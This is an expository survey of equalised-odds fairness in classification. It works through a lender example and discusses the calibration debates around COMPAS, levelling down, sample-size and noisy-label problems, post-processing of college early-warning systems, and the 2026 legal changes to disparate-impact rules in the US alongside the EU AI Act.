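No such assumption works for exact equalised odds. When the shared point is strictly inside a group's hull, everybody in that group is tied, however finely the score distinguishes them. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025) overlook this case in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*. For single constraints, they derive thresholds for each group and add a term for ties, so that anyone whose adjusted value is exactly zero may be accepted with some fixed probability α. They also note in their proof for these constraints that the solution may not be unique. They then extend the result to equalised odds, for any tolerance from 0 to 1, but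 the formula they give has no term for ties, and a person is accepted only if the adjusted value is strictly positive.

With the lender's prices, that formula would refuse all of group A, where every adjusted value is zero, and accept "medium or above" in B, giving an equalised-odds gap of 0.80. Restoring the term for ties would not help, because accepting everybody in A with the same probability α puts the group on the diagonal at (α, α). Different prices would not help either, because no single threshold in A reaches (0.40, 0.80). The problem remains if the lender allows a small tolerance r. The lender would then keep B where it is and move A to (0.40 − r, 0.80 + r), which stays strictly inside A's hull until r reaches about 0.106.

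Jiang and Dobriban attribute the broader claim, which covers a family of fairness constraints, to a 2019 paper by Celis and colleagues. That claim holds for a single constraint of the kinds described above. It also holds for equalised odds when the best shared point lies on every group's curve, as it does for groups P and Q, but the claim fails for groups A and B.

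## 2016 to 2026: the dispute over calibration and over making one group's decisions worse

Hardt and colleagues, and the theorists who followed them, took equalised odds as the goal and looked for the way to reach it with the lowest expected loss. Other researchers doubted the goal. Some objected that an acceptance would mean different things in different groups. Others objected that one group gets worse decisions while the other may gain nothing, or that a fair decision-maker should apply the same threshold to everyone.

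### What an acceptance means in each group

At (0.40, 0.80), the lender's cheapest point with equalised odds, 80 of every 120 accepted applicants repay, or 67%. This share is the same in both groups because half of each group would repay. If the lender applied the same two rates to 200 applicants from a group in which only 20% would repay, it would accept 32 of the 40 repayers and 64 of the 160 defaulters, so only 33% of its borrowers from that group would repay.

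The share of accepted people who have the positive outcome is the positive predictive value (PPV). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave an identity that links it to the base rate p and the two rates in equalised odds:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, their PPVs must differ unless the rule produces no false positives. In that case every acceptance is correct, so both PPVs are 1.

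Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that black and white defendants rated high risk were equally likely to reoffend.

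Both were right. The "positive" outcome here is reoffending, and its base rate in Chouldechova's data was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants. The factor p/(1 − p) is therefore 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If the PPVs are equal, the ratio of FPR to TPR has to be 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. A score is calibrated if, among the people in each group who get a score of 0.7, 70% have the positive outcome, and likewise for every other value. When base rates differ, a calibrated score cannot also have the same average among the positives of each group and the same average among the negatives, unless it predicts perfectly. The proof is short. Calibration makes the scores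 in a group add up to its number of positives. If x is the average score of the negatives and y that of the positives, then

(1 − p)x + py = p

Each base rate gives a different line, and any two of these lines meet only at the point x = 0, y = 1, where prediction is perfect.

How much the loss of calibration matters depends on who uses the output. A lender that uses the 2016 method can still keep a calibrated score for its own forecasts, but a judge may see only a risk rating. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) warn in *On Fairness and Calibration* that if the same estimate means different things for black and white defendants, judges have a reason to take race into account when they read it.

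### Ways around the conflict

Pleiss and colleagues looked for a method that keeps calibration and gives up part of equalised odds. They start with a calibrated score for each group and equalise one kind of error, or one weighted sum of the two kinds. The errors are averages over scores: the average score among negatives, and the average shortfall from 1 among positives. In the group with the smaller error, the method picks people at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated, because people picked at random have the positive outcome at the base rate. The share of people to pick is

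(target error − present error) / (error if everyone got the base rate − present error)

Suppose again that group B has only 50 repayers, spread over the grades as before, so that its base rate is one third. The lender turns each grade into a calibrated score, the share of people in that group with that grade who repay. Defaulters then score 0.26 on average in group A and 0.28 in group B. To equalise these averages, the lender replaces the scores of 9% of group A with 0.5. Repayers' original scores fall short of 1 by an average of 0.26 in A and 0.57 in B. The lender cannot equalise these shortfalls, because even giving everyone in A a score of 0.5 raises A's shortfall only to 0.50.

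Pleiss and colleagues had the same problem with COMPAS. To match the false positive error of black defendants, they would have needed a score for white defendants that was less informative than the base rate alone. They also tried the method on income and heart-disease data. It did little harm only on the heart-disease data, where the middle-aged and older groups already had nearly the same weighted error.

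The method equalises only one error. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no calibrated score can equalise two when base rates differ, unless prediction is perfect. On the income data, equalising the shortfall between men and women widened the gap in the other error. Pleiss and colleagues say this must happen, but in the lender's case the other gap narrows slightly, from 0.30 to 0.28. The equality carries over to decisions only if the lender accepts each applicant with a probability equal to the score. If the lender applies a threshold to the score instead, error rates can still differ between the groups.

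Pleiss and colleagues were unhappy with their own solution because it uses randomisation to make one group's predictions worse. But no other calibrated method would make fewer errors, so they advise practitioners to choose between calibration and equal error rates.

*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) proposes a rule that defers some decisions to somebody else. The rule chooses whom to defer at random, with probabilities that depend on group and score, so that the remaining people's scores have the same distribution in every group. Their base rates are then equal across groups too, so any common threshold gives the same error rates and predictive values in every group.

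For example, suppose a calibrated score is always either 0.8 or 0.2. One group has 100 people at each score, and another has 50 people at 0.8 and 150 at 0.2. If the lender defers 100 of those 150, the remaining people in each group are split evenly between the two scores. Accepting everyone at 0.8 then gives a TPR of 0.80, an FPR of 0.20 and a PPV of 80% among the remaining people in both groups.

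The 100 deferred people still need a decision. If the next decision-maker refuses them all, the second group's overall TPR falls to 0.57 and its FPR to 0.08. Canetti and colleagues accept that the impossibility results still apply to the process as a whole. On COMPAS data for 5,278 defendants, they had to defer about 25% of decisions when they deferred only white defendants or equal shares of both groups, and about 36% when they deferred only black defendants. Many of the deferred cases had very high or very low scores, where the tool's predictions were relatively confident. Deferral can also mean that a defendant has to wait in jail for another hearing.

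These methods all take base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let them respond to the decision rule. In their model, people choose whether to comply with a requirement, such as a tax law, and complying raises their chance of a favourable decision from the FPR to the TPR. If a favourable decision is worth r to a person, that person complies when the cost of doing so is at most

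r × (TPR − FPR)

The institution first equalises the error rates by randomised post-processing. It then sets r separately for each group, so that the same share of each group complies. Base rates and predictive values are then equal across groups.

In one of Penn and Patty's examples, the cost of complying follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 in one group and on 1 in the other. With no reward, 50% of the first group and 16% of the second comply. At error rates of (0.40, 0.80), a favourable decision has to be worth 2.5 units more to the second group for the two groups to comply equally. The same decision then has different consequences depending on the group. Penn and Patty describe this as a new kind of unequal treatment and do not recommend it as a general remedy. A single reward for both groups can be enough to equalise compliance if the two cost distributions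 cross at a positive cost. The model applies only to behaviour that can still change, which rules out medical diagnoses and past convictions.

### Levelling down

When the lender in the main example adopts equalised odds, all 25 of its extra errors are in group A, and nothing changes in group B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down", which means closing a gap by making decisions worse for the better-served group without directly benefiting the other.

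Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The hospital can first flag more Black patients as at risk, accepting more unnecessary scans, until there are too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it only by telling some white patients it had flagged that their risk is low. It then misses more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient is better off.

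The lender's result holds whenever one group's ROC curve is below the other's throughout and base rates and costs are the same in both groups. The shared point that costs the lender least is the one it would have chosen anyway for the group with the lower curve, so that group's error rates do not change.

When base rates differ, the worse-predicted group can gain from equalised odds. If group B has only 50 repayers, the rule with the fewest errors accepts only high-grade applicants in that group, and 25 of the 50 repayers get loans. The shared point with the fewest errors is still (0.40, 0.80), so under equalised odds 40 of the 50 get loans. The lender's errors rise from 80 to 110, with 25 of the extra errors in group A and five in group B.

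Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran example code from two toolkits. With Fairlearn and American census data, they equalised acceptance rates, TPRs and true negative rates in turn. With AIF360, they reweighted German credit data. Each time, the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's rate fell. These runs did not use randomised thresholds or impose equalised odds, so they do not show how often the 2016 method levels down. Developers can miss the problem if they see only the gap between two groups, because they cannot tell from it which group's rate moved.

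Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose setting a minimum rate for every group. The lender could require a TPR of at least 0.90, which group A already meets under "medium or above". In group B, the lender would also have to accept half of the low-grade applicants, which would move the group to (0.70, 0.90). The lender would make 115 errors, five fewer than under equalised odds, and nobody in A would lose a loan. But 30 more of B's defaulters would get one, and the equalised-odds gap would grow to 0.45. No rule based on the present grades can bring B to A's point of (0.25, 0.90), so a lender that wants both rates equal at that level needs better information about B.

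### The argument from incentives

Hardt and colleagues reply that the losses equalised odds imposes on the decision-maker give it a reason to get that information. A company can pay for better data, while the people it scores cannot. Without a fairness requirement, a company may decide that predicting well for a small group is not worth the expense. The table shows how many errors the lender would avoid if it made B's grades as accurate as A's.

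| Size of group B | With no fairness requirement | Under equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| 200 applicants | 25 | 50 |
| 20 applicants | 2.5 | 27.5 |

Equalised odds doubles the reward for improving B's grades when the groups are the same size, and multiplies it by eleven when B is small.

The lender does have an incentive to improve its grades for group B, but it does not bear all the harm. Ten repayers in group A lose their loans in the meantime. In cancer screening, patients would bear much of the harm. A lender can also leave the market, as this one would at a cost ratio of six to one.

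Hardt and colleagues support their claim with reasoning and do not report how any company behaved. Mittelstadt and colleagues fear the opposite effect, that levelling down will undermine harder remedies such as better data and wider access to healthcare. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) provide some indirect evidence that predictions can be improved. They trained a new model on Broward County's own records, and its area under the ROC curve was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS. The improvement was small, and no fairness requirement prompted it.

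### The case for one threshold

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used their new model to estimate how much equal false positive rates would reduce public safety. They studied 3,377 black and white defendants and counted an arrest for a violent crime within two years as the positive outcome. Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. They split the data at random 100 times, each time choosing thresholds on 70% of it and measuring the results on the rest.

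To prevent as much violent crime as possible, the best rule is to detain everyone above a single risk threshold. The table compares three fairness requirements with that rule. "Low risk" refers to people who would be released under the single threshold.

| Requirement | Detainees who are low risk | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
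| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

Under the single threshold, 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants were detained. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the rates were 32% for black defendants and 14% for white defendants.

The study did not test equalised odds. Because equalised odds also requires equal TPRs, it should worsen outcomes at least as much for the same number of detainees.

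Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* later did, that unequal error rates can result from how risk is spread within each group and do not show that a court has applied unequal standards. Suppose a court detains everyone whose risk is above 30%. In one group of 300 people, everyone has a 20% risk. In another group of 300, 200 people have a 10% risk and 100 have a 40% risk. The average risk is 20% in both groups. The court detains nobody in the first group and 100 people in the second, 60 of whom would not have reoffended. The false positive rate is 0 in the first group and 25% in the second, although the court applies the same threshold to everyone. To equalise the rates, the court would have to treat people with the same risk differently because of their group.

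The paper also gives an example against relying on a common threshold. A court that wants to release every white defendant could ignore their records and give each of them the group's average risk of 20%, while scoring black defendants individually. The scores would be calibrated and the threshold would be the same for everyone, yet the court would never detain a white defendant. Comparing error rates would reveal a disparity that a calibration check misses. It would not prove bad faith, because a court that had no information to tell white defendants apart would have the same error rates as one that ignored it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude that auditors need to inspect how an algorithm works as well as what it decides.

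### The answers of those who defend equal error rates

A common threshold gives the same treatment to people whose predicted risk is the same. Equal error rates give the same chances to people whose outcomes are the same, which is the standpoint Cole took in 1973. Chouldechova shows what unequal rates mean for such people. If a high-risk rating adds a fixed penalty, the average difference in penalty between non-reoffenders in two groups is

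extra penalty × difference in FPR

If detention lasts 60 days, the Broward County rates of 32% and 14% mean that Black defendants who would not have committed a violent crime spend, on average, almost 11 more days in jail than white defendants who would not have. The spread of risk may explain that difference, but it does not reduce the burden. This argument applies only when a high score brings a penalty. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, in which case a false positive may be a benefit.

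Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest reducing the harm while keeping the common threshold. A court could raise the threshold for everyone, or supervise risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them, so that a mistake does them less harm.

McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, finds equalised odds intuitively appealing because no group suffers a disproportionate share of mistakes. He also proved that it brings acceptance rates closer together than base rates are:

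difference in acceptance rates = (TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates

At the shared point (0.40, 0.80), groups with base rates of 50% and 20% have acceptance rates of 60% and 48%. The 30-percentage-point difference in base rates becomes a 12-point difference in acceptance rates, and a less accurate shared point would shrink it further.

Whether a smaller difference in decisions between groups is a merit depends partly on how accurate the records are. If police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, arrests overstate the difference in offending, and the smaller difference in decisions may be closer to the truth. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider it less serious for violent crime. However, equalised odds does not reliably correct for it, because its error rates are calculated from the same records.

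Penn and Patty's model provides another possible defence of equalised odds. When a favourable decision is worth the same to everyone, equal error rates give people in every group the same incentive to comply. Suppose people can become applicants who would repay by putting their finances in order before they apply for a loan. Under "medium or above", doing so raises the chance of a loan by 65 percentage points in group A but by only 40 in group B. Equalised odds removes this difference by cutting the incentive in group A to 40 points, so the objection to levelling down applies to incentives as well.

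## 2017 to 2026: limited samples, uncertain group labels and the law

The arguments for and against equalised odds mostly assume that each group's error rates are known. A lender has to estimate them from past cases, which requires enough cases, each person's group, and a reliable record of who repaid. To apply the 2016 method, the lender also needs legal permission to use an applicant's group when deciding whether to lend.

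### How many records the method needs

A rule with equal error rates on a sample will almost certainly have unequal rates in the population. Exact equality may not be possible even on the sample, as Woodworth and colleagues showed with a small example. Suppose the sample contains two repayers from one group and three from the other. Without randomness, the TPR can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group, and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second. The lender can match the rates only by accepting all five repayers or none. A randomised rule could give each repayer a 60% chance of acceptance, but this equalises only the expected rates, because the actual rates on the sample can still take only the values listed above.

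Woodworth and colleagues therefore tested for approximate equality. Their test measures the equalised-odds gap on n independent cases and raises an alarm if it exceeds α/2. Let P be the share of the population in the rarest combination of group and outcome. If

n > 16 ln(32/δ) / (α²P)

then, with probability above 1 − δ, the test correctly passes a rule that has no gap in the population and correctly flags one whose gap is at least α. It promises nothing about gaps in between.

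With α, δ and P all equal to 0.05, the formula gives about 827,000 records, of which about 41,000 belong to the rarest combination. This is sufficient but not necessary. A rougher calculation with the normal distribution suggests that about 4,000 people in each combination, or 80,000 records in all, would usually be enough.

The lender in the main example has only 400 applicants. If they are a random sample from a large population, the measured FPR difference of 0.15 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.28. Such errors carry over into the correction. If group B's true FPR under "medium or above" is 0.45, a lender that moves group A to 0.40 leaves a gap of 0.05 without knowing it.

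Small groups need much larger samples because n is inversely proportional to P. If a group makes up 1% of applicants and one fifth of its members have the rarer outcome, P is 0.002 and the formula gives about 20.7 million records. Combining characteristics creates many small groups. Three yes-or-no characteristics produce eight groups, and so sixteen combinations of group and outcome. Even if all sixteen were equally common, the formula would give about 660,000 records. The number needed in practice would be somewhat higher, because Woodworth and colleagues proved the formula for only two groups.

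The lender can save effort by collecting extra records only from the small group, because precision depends on the number of people in each combination. Woodworth and colleagues chose their definition of the gap partly to encourage this. If the gap were a difference in shares of the whole population, a lender could treat a very small group as badly as it liked and stay within the tolerance.

### When some group labels are wrong

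Past records often contain a guess at each person's group, made by a third party or a statistical model. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, asked whether the 2016 correction still helps when the lender fits it to such labels. They assumed that the lender knows the true group of each new applicant, as an employer might, and they ignored sampling error. For two groups and yes-or-no decisions, they proved that the correction cannot increase the difference in either error rate if two conditions hold:

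- Among people with the same true group and outcome, the original decision is independent of the recorded label.
- For each outcome, the share of group A labelled as B and the share of group B labelled as A add up to at most 1, and neither share is 1.

If the second sum is strictly below 1, the correction shrinks any difference that existed.

The table applies this result to the lender's "medium or above" decisions, assuming that label errors are random and equally common in both groups.

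| Wrong labels in past records | Equalised-odds gap after correction | Wrong decisions in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 120 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 111 |
| 40% | 0.11 | 101 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 95 |

Random mistakes in the group labels mix the two groups together, so their error rates look more alike than they are and the lender corrects too little. When half the labels are wrong, they carry no information, so the groups look identical and the lender doesn't change its decisions. The milder correction also adds fewer errors. Awasthi and colleagues proved that this always happens in balanced cases like the lender's, provided the original decisions are better than chance. They had conjectured that it held more generally, but their simulations produced exceptions.

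The first condition is harder to trust than the second. It is plausible if someone infers race from surnames while the lender predicts repayment from income. It is much less plausible if both the guess and the score use postcodes, because the people with wrong labels will then tend to have unusual scores for their group. Awasthi and colleagues showed that even a moderate violation of the first condition, or a tiny violation of the second, can leave a larger difference than the lender started with. They advise anyone who expects a violation not to use the correction.

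### Group labels randomised for privacy

Often the lender does not know the true group of new applicants either. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, note that American credit card companies may not ask applicants their race. They propose that people randomise their own answers before handing them over. With two groups, for example, each person might report the true group with probability 0.8 and the other group with probability 0.2. Nobody who holds the data then knows any individual's group for certain. For k groups, the probability of a true report is

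e^ε / (k − 1 + e^ε)

where a smaller ε gives more privacy. Reporting truthfully 80% of the time corresponds to ε = ln 4, or about 1.39.

A lender that applies the 2016 correction to these reports as if they were true will wrongly conclude that the groups' rates are equal. In the main example, its records would show both reported groups at (0.37, 0.82). The true rates would be (0.328, 0.848) in group A and (0.412, 0.792) in group B, a gap of 0.084. Group B would do slightly worse on both rates than before the correction, because the lender would apply group A's randomisation to the members of B who reported A.

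The lender can correct for false reports by using their known probability. Under its original rule, the FPRs of the two reported groups differ by 0.09. With equal group sizes and base rates, random reporting shrinks the true difference by a factor of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the true difference is 0.09/0.6 = 0.15. In general, the lender solves a system of linear equations, and the solution also gives the number of people in each true group with each outcome. This method works only if the original rule ignores the reports. Mozannar and colleagues proved that such a rule satisfies equalised odds for the true groups exactly when it does so for the reported ones.

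Their full method splits the past cases in two. The developer uses the first half to train a rule that relies only on the other features and has roughly equal error rates across the reported groups. The developer then uses the second half to fit a modified version of the 2016 correction, which uses each person's reported group but equalises the error rates recovered for the true groups.

The second step, applied to the lender's existing decisions, changes nothing for people who report B. Among those who report A, the lender accepts 80% of the people it used to approve and 36% of those it used to reject. Both true groups are then at (0.427, 0.782), and the lender makes 129 wrong decisions, nine more than it would make if it knew everybody's group.

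Privacy also raises the number of records the lender needs. Mozannar and colleagues express the penalty through

C = (k − 2 + e^ε) / (e^ε − 1)

In their bound, the error in measuring the gap is proportional to C²/√n, so the number of records needed for a given precision grows with C⁴. With two groups, C⁴ is about 3 if people report truthfully 80% of the time, and 81 if they report truthfully 60% of the time. Like Woodworth and colleagues' formula, this is an upper limit, so real requirements may be lower.

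### When the recorded outcome is wrong or changes

Even with accurate group labels, equalised odds can fail if the recorded outcomes are wrong. Suppose a clerical fault records 20 of group B's 100 repayers as defaulters, whatever their grades. Under "medium or above", the lender measures B's FPR as 0.47 instead of 0.40 and raises group A's FPR to match. The odds look equal in the records, but the true FPRs are 0.47 for A and 0.40 for B, and no check based on the same records can reveal the difference.

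Definitions can distort outcomes as much as mistakes do. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied early warning systems, which colleges use to predict which students will not finish their programmes. The Ontario college whose data they used counts students as unsuccessful if they fail, withdraw or transfer elsewhere, so a student who leaves for lack of money counts the same as one who fails.

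Using the predictions can also change the outcomes. The college had offered support to struggling students for years but could not supply records of who received it. Suppose 100 students would succeed without help and 100 would not, and the system predicts success for 80 of the first group and 40 of the second. Advisers then help the 60 students it correctly predicted would fail, and half of them succeed. The records now show 130 successes and 70 failures, and the system had predicted success for 80 of the successes and 40 of the failures. The measured TPR falls from 0.80 to 0.62 and the FPR rises from 0.40 to 0.57, although the predictions are the same. If the help works better in one demographic group than in another, a gap between their measured rates will appear that is not caused by the quality of the predictions.

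A lender faces a related problem, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Its recorded error rates cover only people whom some lender accepted.

### Correcting a vendor's model from outside

Many colleges buy their early warning systems and cannot inspect or retrain them. Post-processing seems well suited to this situation. McConvey and colleagues tested six post-processing methods under these limits, but not the randomised thresholds of 2016. They could not experiment on the vendor's system, so they trained a replacement of the same general type on the college's data and treated it as if they could not inspect or retrain it. Their data covered 168,550 students, of whom they held out 42,138 to measure the results.

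A positive prediction here means the student is predicted to succeed. A false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts, and a false negative is a successful student who takes up an adviser's time. The table gives the results for domestic and international students.

| Method | Domestic: (FPR, TPR) | International: (FPR, TPR) | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | (0.438, 0.921) | (0.563, 0.981) | 0.125 |
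| One threshold tuned for fairness | (0.499, 0.948) | (0.564, 0.981) | 0.065 |
| Separate rescaling of each group's scores | (0.438, 0.921) | (0.563, 0.981) | 0.125 |
| Relabelling borderline cases by group | (0.384, 0.883) | (0.582, 0.983) | 0.198 |
| Flipping predictions with high "bias scores" | (0.438, 0.921) | (0.551, 0.978) | 0.113 |
| Replacing predictions that depend on group | (0.438, 0.921) | (0.773, 0.990) | 0.335 |
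| Predicting success for half of each group | (0.164, 0.629) | (0.087, 0.500) | 0.129 |

The tuned threshold halved the gap, but largely by missing more of the struggling domestic students. Two methods widened the gap because McConvey and colleagues' implementations favoured whichever group was smaller. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often. When the researchers instead favoured the group for which the model predicted success less often, relabelling borderline cases narrowed the difference in predicted success rates from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points, and the other method changed nothing.

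The last method in the table flags about half of all students. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. The original thresholds flagged between 8% and 25% of students, depending on the group, which is closer to what advisers can handle.

The researchers use "fairness theatre" to mean corrections that improve the reported metric while students' burdens stay the same or get worse. In their clearest example, flipping predictions with high bias scores cut the TPR difference between women and men from 0.035 to 0.003. But the share of struggling students the system missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men.

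Error rates are hard to estimate for small groups. The test data contained only 42 students whose gender the college recorded as unknown, a category that included non-binary students, and the published rates imply that 18 of them succeeded. The apparent improvement in their TPR from 0.667 to 0.722 amounts to one more correct prediction among those 18.

The study covers one college, and the researchers could not check their replacement model against the vendor's. Some of the failures also came from their choice to treat the smaller group as disadvantaged, though a college with the same limited access could easily do the same. Such a college could at least check both error rates in every group, and the number of flagged students, before adopting a correction. McConvey and colleagues also recommend contracts that require vendors to disclose how they built the model, submit to regular audits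 and provide remedies when disparities exceed an agreed limit. They would give student boards authority over the fairness criterion, since choosing one means deciding which errors matter most.

### Whether the law allows group-specific rules

Under the 2016 method, two applicants with the same score can have different chances of acceptance because they belong to different groups. American law calls intentional differences of this kind disparate treatment. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral policy harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. Equalised odds can reduce disparate impact, but achieving it with randomised group thresholds involves disparate treatment.

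In employment, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Drawing the cut-offs at random does not avoid this ban if the probabilities depend on the group. An employer's fear of a disparate-impact claim is also not a sufficient defence on its own. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion test because of the racial pattern in those results.

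The Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age (Mayer Brown, 2026). If groups A and B were races or sexes, the lender could not lawfully give a third of A's lower-graded applicants a loan by lottery while applying a different rule to B. Special purpose credit programmes once gave lenders some room to favour disadvantaged groups, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) restricted them in April 2026 in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as criteria for such programmes, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026).

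The same rule, effective 21 July 2026, removed a reason for lenders to equalise error rates. Under the rule, the Act does not provide for the "effects test", another name for disparate-impact liability (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). Mortgage lenders still face such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court has read to allow them. Advocacy groups and companies that test lending models for bias sued over the rule, but they did not ask the court to block it before July (National Mortgage News, *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

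The CFPB was following a wider policy. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability and to remove it from their regulations. Several agencies acted on it in 2026:

- In June, the Justice Department announced its conclusion that the employment guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) were unconstitutional, because they pressured employers to discriminate by race.
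- In July, the Education Department rescinded its own disparate-impact rule, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- By August, the Federal Trade Commission had ended its enforcement of such claims, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

The EEOC has also asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw its guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

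An executive order cannot repeal a statute. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's opinion does not end private claims or state-law claims. Employers can therefore still lose a disparate-impact case, but Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for them to decide whether to keep testing for unintended bias.

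Data on groups may become scarcer too. In July 2026 the EEOC voted to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). These reports contain no scores or outcomes, so nobody could fit a correction using them alone.

European law is more permissive about collecting such data. Under Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system may exceptionally process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many that assess creditworthiness, job applicants or students. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data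 and delete it once the bias has been corrected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

Article 10(5) is better suited to auditing a system or fitting its thresholds than to running the finished rule, which needs every new applicant's group for as long as it is in use. Even where processing the data is permitted, EU equality law separately governs whether people may be treated differently because of it. That law can be strict even when group differences are statistically real. In 2011, for example, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums on actuarial grounds.

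A developer who may use group labels during training but not when making decisions can look for a single rule that ignores the group and still has nearly equal error rates across groups. Accepting good records, in Woodworth and colleagues' example, is one such rule. But the available features may not allow one. With only the three grades of the main example, the lender's only such rule is to treat every applicant alike, whatever the grade.

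## 2019 to 2026: objections to deciding by chance, and ways to limit it

A lender with good records and legal permission to use group membership still has to justify deciding some loans by lottery. In the main example, the rule built from the grades gives each of 120 applicants in group A a one-in-three chance of a loan and uses no randomness in group B. Some critics object to any use of chance in such decisions, and others to the way the 2016 method distributes it. Researchers have since looked for rules that keep the error rates equal but are smoother, repeatable or not random.

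### Different answers for the same grade

When the lender draws lots separately for two medium-grade applicants in group A, they get different answers 44% of the time (2 × 1/3 × 2/3). The lender cannot give the refused applicant a reason that does not apply equally to the accepted one. It also has no useful advice for someone with a low grade, because moving up to medium would leave their chance of a loan at one third.

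A refused applicant may also apply again. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, point out that even a random classifier that is right 99% of the time on each case will probably make a mistake if someone tries a few hundred times. If everyone the lender refuses reapplies just once and gets a new draw, medium- and low-grade applicants in A end up with a 5/9 chance of a loan. A's TPR rises from 0.80 to 0.87 and its FPR from 0.40 to 0.60. Applicants in B gain nothing by reapplying, because their rule is fixed. The equalised-odds gap is then 0.20, larger than the 0.15 the lender started with. To prevent this, the lender has to record each person's first draw and reuse it.

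Tang and Zhang worry that decision-makers could misuse the random step by replacing it in practice with fixed decisions, which would generally be unfair. For example, an official who dislikes a result could rerun the program until it gives a different one. For decisions that greatly affect a person, Tang and Zhang recommend criteria that take more account of the individual than group error rates do.

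### Odds that stay flat and then jump

Small and colleagues applied the 2016 method to the 2003 credit scores, using a scale with much smaller numbers than the 620 mentioned earlier. White applicants with scores from 25 up to 50 all get a 50% chance of a loan. An applicant at 25 has the same chance as one at 49.5, despite being 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant at 24.5 has no chance, although they are only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one at 25.

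Black applicants with scores from 23.5 up to 85 have a 97.2% chance of a loan. No white applicant has that chance, and no black applicant has a 50% chance. Small and colleagues regard this as a separate kind of unfairness. Their criterion of "equalised individual odds" requires that if someone in one group has a given chance of acceptance, someone in every other group has it too. They call this a relatively weak requirement, and breaking it here seems to do little harm, since white applicants with scores of 50 or more are certain of a loan.

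The jumps matter more. Individual fairness, in its usual form, requires similar people to have similar chances:

difference in chance ≤ L × difference in score

for some fixed number L. No L is large enough at a threshold, where the chance changes abruptly between two almost equal scores. But randomisation does not cause this problem. A single fixed threshold takes the chance from 0 to 100% in one step, and the 2016 rule divides that step into two smaller ones.

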